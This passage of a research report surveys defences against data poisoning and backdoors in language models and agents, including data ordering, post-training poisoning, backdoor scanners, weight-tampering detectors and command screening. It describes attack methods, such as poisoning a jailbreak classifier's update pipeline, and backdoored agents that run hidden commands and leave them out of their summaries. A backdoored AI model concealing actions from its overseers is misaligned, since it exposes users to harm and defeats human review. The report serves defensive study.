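In May 2025, US security agencies, including the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published guidance on AI data security with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend that organisations choose reliable sources, track provenance, verify data with hashes and sign revisions digitally. The guidance also covers the poisoning of web datasets, including through the expired-domain attack. Following the recommendations would make that attack and tampering in storage much harder. But the guidance is voluntary, and its advice to check data for malicious content before use, though sensible, runs into the false-alarm problem when applied to a web crawl.

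The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. Providers must name their main public datasets and describe other sources, such as licensed and synthetic data. For text they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected, with a lower requirement for small companies.

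The template mainly serves copyright holders and others who want to know whether a model trained on their material. It could also reveal a heavy reliance on a particular kind of source, such as state media in one language. An attacker with a few hundred pages would probably not appear in it, because small domains fall below the cut-off and comments on a large site are listed under that site's name. A summary of domains also can't show which pages remained after filtering or how often the model trained on them.

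### Datasets that look harmless separately

Source records encourage developers to approve datasets one at a time, which would miss poison that works only when datasets are combined, as in *Homeopathic Learning*. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 datasets can form about a million combinations.

Developers only need to test the mixture they intend to use, not every combination. They could train a small model on a sample of that mixture and test it, then repeat the test whenever they add or remove a source. The sample has to be large enough to include enough poisoned documents for the attack to work. A 1% sample of a corpus with 250 harmful documents would contain about two or three of them, too few for the gibberish backdoor to appear. Developers could avoid this by keeping all the documents from a suspect source and sampling only the rest, but they would need to know which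 source to suspect. This would also change the ratio of poisoned to clean data, which some attacks depend on.

*Homeopathic Learning* suggests removing source tags from the training text. Developers can still preserve the provenance by keeping the tags in a separate record that auditors can use but the model never trains on.

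## Protecting the rest of the training pipeline

Filters won't catch every harmful document in a corpus of 10 billion documents, so developers also need defences at later stages. After assembling the corpus, they choose the order of the text, add post-training data, test the finished model and decide what it may do once deployed. Corpus growth weakens some of the defences at these stages but hardly affects others.

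### Putting trusted text last

Models forget earlier training data, so a developer could place less trusted web text early in pretraining and text from well-documented sources at the end. The memorization experiments that varied timing support this, as do Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs in which clean examples followed the poisoned ones. Many developers already save their best material for last, so the change would take little extra work.

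How much this helps depends on the length of the trusted stage and the size of the model. In the toy model of exposure and forgetting, the fraction of a pattern's strength that remains after T tokens of trusted text is

remaining = exp(−kT)

where k is the forgetting rate per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, k was about 2 × 10^−11 for benchmark questions. Scaling the upper limit for the gibberish backdoor to the same model size gives about 4 × 10^−12. The table assumes that k falls in proportion to model size.

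| Model size | Trusted text at the end | Benchmark question, strength remaining | Gibberish backdoor, strength remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 100 billion tokens | 14% | at least 65% |
| 70 billion | 100 billion tokens | 82% | at least 96% |
| 70 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 14% | at least 65% |

On these rough numbers, ordering protects private text and test questions much better than it protects against backdoors. A trusted stage of fixed length also does less for a larger model, so developers would need to lengthen it as they scale up, which is difficult because trusted text is scarce. The real effect could be weaker still, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which slows forgetting.

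The trusted stage then becomes the better target for an attacker, because the model retains the most from that stage and the attacker's text competes with a much smaller amount of clean text. The risk is greater if "trusted" only means that a quality classifier gave a page a high score, since those classifiers also accept a good deal of faulty text. It would be safer to order the training data by source than by classifier score.

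A small stage is also much easier to audit. Suppose it holds 100 billion tokens, or about 60 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, and 250 of those documents are poisoned. An auditor reading at random would need to read about 700,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. At a minute per document, that would take one person about six years of work, compared with about 1,000 years for a corpus of 10 billion documents with the same number poisoned. This advantage lasts only if the stage stays small while the rest of the corpus grows, but larger models need a longer stage.

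No one has tested how the order of pretraining data affects agent backdoors. Clean fine-tuning strengthened Hu and colleagues' command backdoor, so clean text at the end of pretraining may not remove it. An experiment could place the same poisoned documents in the first half of pretraining, the second half or a final high-quality stage, and compare the backdoors after identical post-training.

### Small datasets from many suppliers

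Post-training data comes from contractors, users, public repositories and other models. These datasets are separate from the pretraining corpus and much smaller, so growth in D does not dilute poison in them. An attacker who can contribute to one also does not have to get poison past the crawler and web filters.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) described how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) tested both routes and added a third, in which the attacker poisons the environment where an agent collects its training experience. A small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time.

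Unlike a web crawl, a fine-tuning set is small enough for people to check by hand. If 50 of 150,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 9,000 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a minute per example, that takes about 150 hours. The check only works if the reader can recognize a poisoned example. The short, innocuous answers that Draganov and colleagues used to transmit a preference would pass it.

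Many developers also use a language model to expand their post-training data, which can multiply any poisoned examples in it. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that updates a safety classifier. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the system has a language model write variants of it and trains the classifier on them. Huang and colleagues say Anthropic uses this framework in its production safeguards, but they tested their attack on a reconstruction built around Meta's LlamaGuard 4.

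Each submitted jailbreak became about three training examples on average, so 18 poisoned submissions could make up 1% of a set of 6,000. This was enough to make the classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. In one version of the attack, it blocked up to 100% of harmless requests with a feature the attacker chose, such as a particular format. Attacks on five academic subjects made it block an average of 77.8% of harmless questions in the targeted subject but only 4.7% in the others, so a developer who checked only the overall false-alarm rate might not notice. In another version, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests with a chosen feature.

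Expansion helps an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, but not one that needs a fixed share. If a developer writes ten variants of every jailbreak instead of three, the number of poisoned examples more than triples, while their share of the jailbreaks stays the same because clean examples multiply equally. An attack that needs a fixed number then takes less than a third as many submissions. The real gain is probably smaller, because variants of one submission may teach the classifier less than separate examples would. Varying the expansion factor would test this directly, but *Rapid Poison* doesn't do so.

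A developer can limit the damage by capping how many examples come from any one contributor, and by counting them after synthetic examples have been generated. The developer must therefore record which text each synthetic example came from.

### Why capability tests miss backdoors

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's questions. If a fraction q of the questions contains the trigger and the backdoor lowers the score on those by d points, the average falls by q × d. If none of the questions contains the trigger, even a perfectly reliable backdoor would not change the score.

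Pallakonda and colleagues demonstrated this with agents that issued a hidden command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models' average scores across 18 benchmarks ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above. Tests of truthfulness, bias and excessive refusal also didn't reliably distinguish the poisoned models from a clean model with the same fine-tuning.

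Running more ordinary prompts is a slow way to find a trigger. If one prompt in a million happens to contain it, a tester needs about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and must then notice the resulting behaviour.

Clean training data makes a backdoor harder to detect in testing, because it teaches the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Among the SilentCall models that learned the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean as poisoned examples issued the command on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned than clean examples had a rate that low. A pretraining corpus contains far more clean text than any realistic amount of poison, so testers can't count on seeing the backdoor behavior without the trigger.

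### Scanning a finished model

Scanning the corpus produces more false alarms as D grows, but scanning the model doesn't, because there is only one model to check no matter how many documents it was trained on. The main question is how much the defender has to know in advance.

A backdoor is very easy to detect when the defender knows its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into separate features, on models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with a language-switching backdoor. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. But defenders rarely know the trigger, and knowing only the bad behaviour helps much less. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger from a known behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

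Microsoft researchers built a scanner that needs to know neither. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner prompts a model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, generates text under 510 different sampling settings, and looks for fragments that recur in the output. It then puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores it on three signs of a trigger:

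- The model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes less varied.
- Its output differs sharply from what it writes without the fragment.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work too.

According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, even a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's weights and works best on fixed outputs. Backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct.

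This method may work less well as the corpus grows. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on a small dataset containing the poison. In pretraining, a larger corpus dilutes verbatim memorization but barely dilutes a simple backdoor, so a model might keep the backdoor and forget the documents that the scanner tries to extract. Even fine-tuning doesn't guarantee memorization. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of it in its own backdoored model.

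As an alternative that doesn't rely on memorization, they train a public model to copy the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure where the two still differ. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy never learns the hidden behaviour, and the two differ most on prompts near the trigger.

The output is a ranking of prompts for a person to inspect. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 puts the most relevant prompts first. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for an arbitrary string used as a trigger, which has few natural neighbours in a set of test prompts. The test set also included a few groups of prompts that the researchers chose for being close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain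 such prompts, which is plausible when the trigger is a topic but less so when it is an obscure string.

Pallakonda and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. At a temperature of 2, their six poisoned models issued the hidden command on 2.1 to 4.1% of ordinary prompts without the trigger, while clean models never issued it in 12,000 trials. This method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the researchers recognized the command because they had planted it. A real defender would need another way to identify a malicious command among the stranger outputs that a high temperature produces.

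In the same study, poisoned fine-tuning moved a model's weights 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the base model's as clean fine-tuning did, by one measure. To check a suspect model this way, a defender has to train a clean model with exactly the same recipe, which the publisher can misstate. The study also had only one clean model at each size, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Tampering that leaves no trace in the data

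An attacker with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without touching the training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that editing a very small part of a finished model is enough. Provenance records and corpus filters can't reveal such a backdoor, however thorough they are.

The researchers built a detector that looks for neurons whose weights are unusual in size or direction. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones, without needing a clean copy of each model for comparison. The edited models in the test were variants of the same three base models used to train the detector, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models. It would probably also do worse on models trained on poisoned data, since ordinary training spreads changes over many more weights than editing does.

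Zeng and colleagues also gave each model to two AI auditors, which could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. The table lists these results alongside those of the other detectors that didn't need the trigger.

| Method | What the defender needs | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
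| Comparison of internal states (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a public comparison model | Ranks prompts, gives no verdict | No rate per model |
| High-temperature sampling (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights and a way to recognize the command | Command appeared in all 6 poisoned models | 0 in 12,000 trials |
| Weight features (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights and known edited models | 32 of 35 models | 3 of 31 models |
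| Audit by GPT-6 Astra (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | 83 of 114 models | 1 of 103, no verdict on the other 102 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | 64 of 114 models | 2 of 103 models |

GPT-6 Astra had a low false-alarm rate, but it almost never cleared a clean model, which limits the usefulness of that low rate. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the 103 clean models but also 47 of the edited ones.

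A developer checking its own model can tolerate a 10% error rate because it would have at most one false alarm to investigate. If a public repository held 100,000 models, 100 of them tampered with, the weight-feature detector would catch about 91 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 9,700 others. The repository would need a quick second check, such as comparing each flagged model with its declared base.

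### What developers would need to disclose

Someone who downloads a model can't make that comparison unless the publisher names the base model and describes the changes. Zeng and colleagues recommend that repositories show this information and any audit results before users download a model. This information is most needed for repackaged versions. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that many people run compressed copies of a model made by a third party, who had the same opportunity to plant a backdoor as the original publisher.

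Developers publish some of their data-cleaning methods, and the technical reports on Beam and Olmo 3 describe corpus filters in detail. But the share of pages a filter removes doesn't show whether it would remove poison, and a description of the corpus doesn't cover who can later change the post-training data or the weights. Banerjee, in a post for the compute policy team at IAPS, a policy institute, treats planted behaviour as an attack on a model's integrity. Assurances about theft don't address such attacks, since a company could keep anyone from copying its weights and still train on a poisoned dataset.

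It would be more useful if developers who plant harmless test backdoors in their own data published how many got through filtering and post-training. They would also need to publish false-alarm rates alongside any detection rates.

### Limiting what a backdoored agent can do

Corpus size least affects the defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. One is least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. An agent without network access can't download an attacker's script or send out a password, whether the backdoor came from 250 documents or 500,000. Zeng and colleagues advise keeping credentials and production systems out of reach, logging commands and network traffic, and requiring approval before an agent does anything consequential.

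These limits also cover attacks that no scan of the model could find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that an attacker can plant a dormant instruction in an agent's stored memory or plugins after a clean model is released. The paper found no public case, up to August 2026, of its full scenario, in which many agents with the same dormant instruction turn destructive together.

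Human approval tends to become less effective as users see an agent do well, because they start to approve its commands automatically and read only its summary. The summary doesn't reveal a backdoor like SilentCall. At the normal sampling setting, none of the poisoned agents mentioned the hidden command in their replies, whereas the original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same command in its history. The poisoned agents had learned to leave the command out because the replies in their training examples did.

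Software can check every command without tiring. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen each command in about 4 milliseconds and sent the most suspicious ones to a language model, which judged whether the user's request justified them. The classifier alone caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model cut that rate to 1.73% and still caught every malicious command. At that rate, an agent that runs 500 legitimate commands a day would trigger about nine false alarms daily.

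The perfect detection rate covers only one malicious command, repeated in thousands of conversations. The result is encouraging because the classifier hadn't been trained on that command, but an attacker could choose one that looks more like routine work. In *Malice in Agentland*, four guardrail models failed to detect or prevent the leaks.

Checking commands is also a poor defence against an agent that writes a subtle flaw into a program, because the command only saves a file, as the user asked. Catching the flaw requires reviewing the code itself, preferably with a reviewer that doesn't share the agent's training data.
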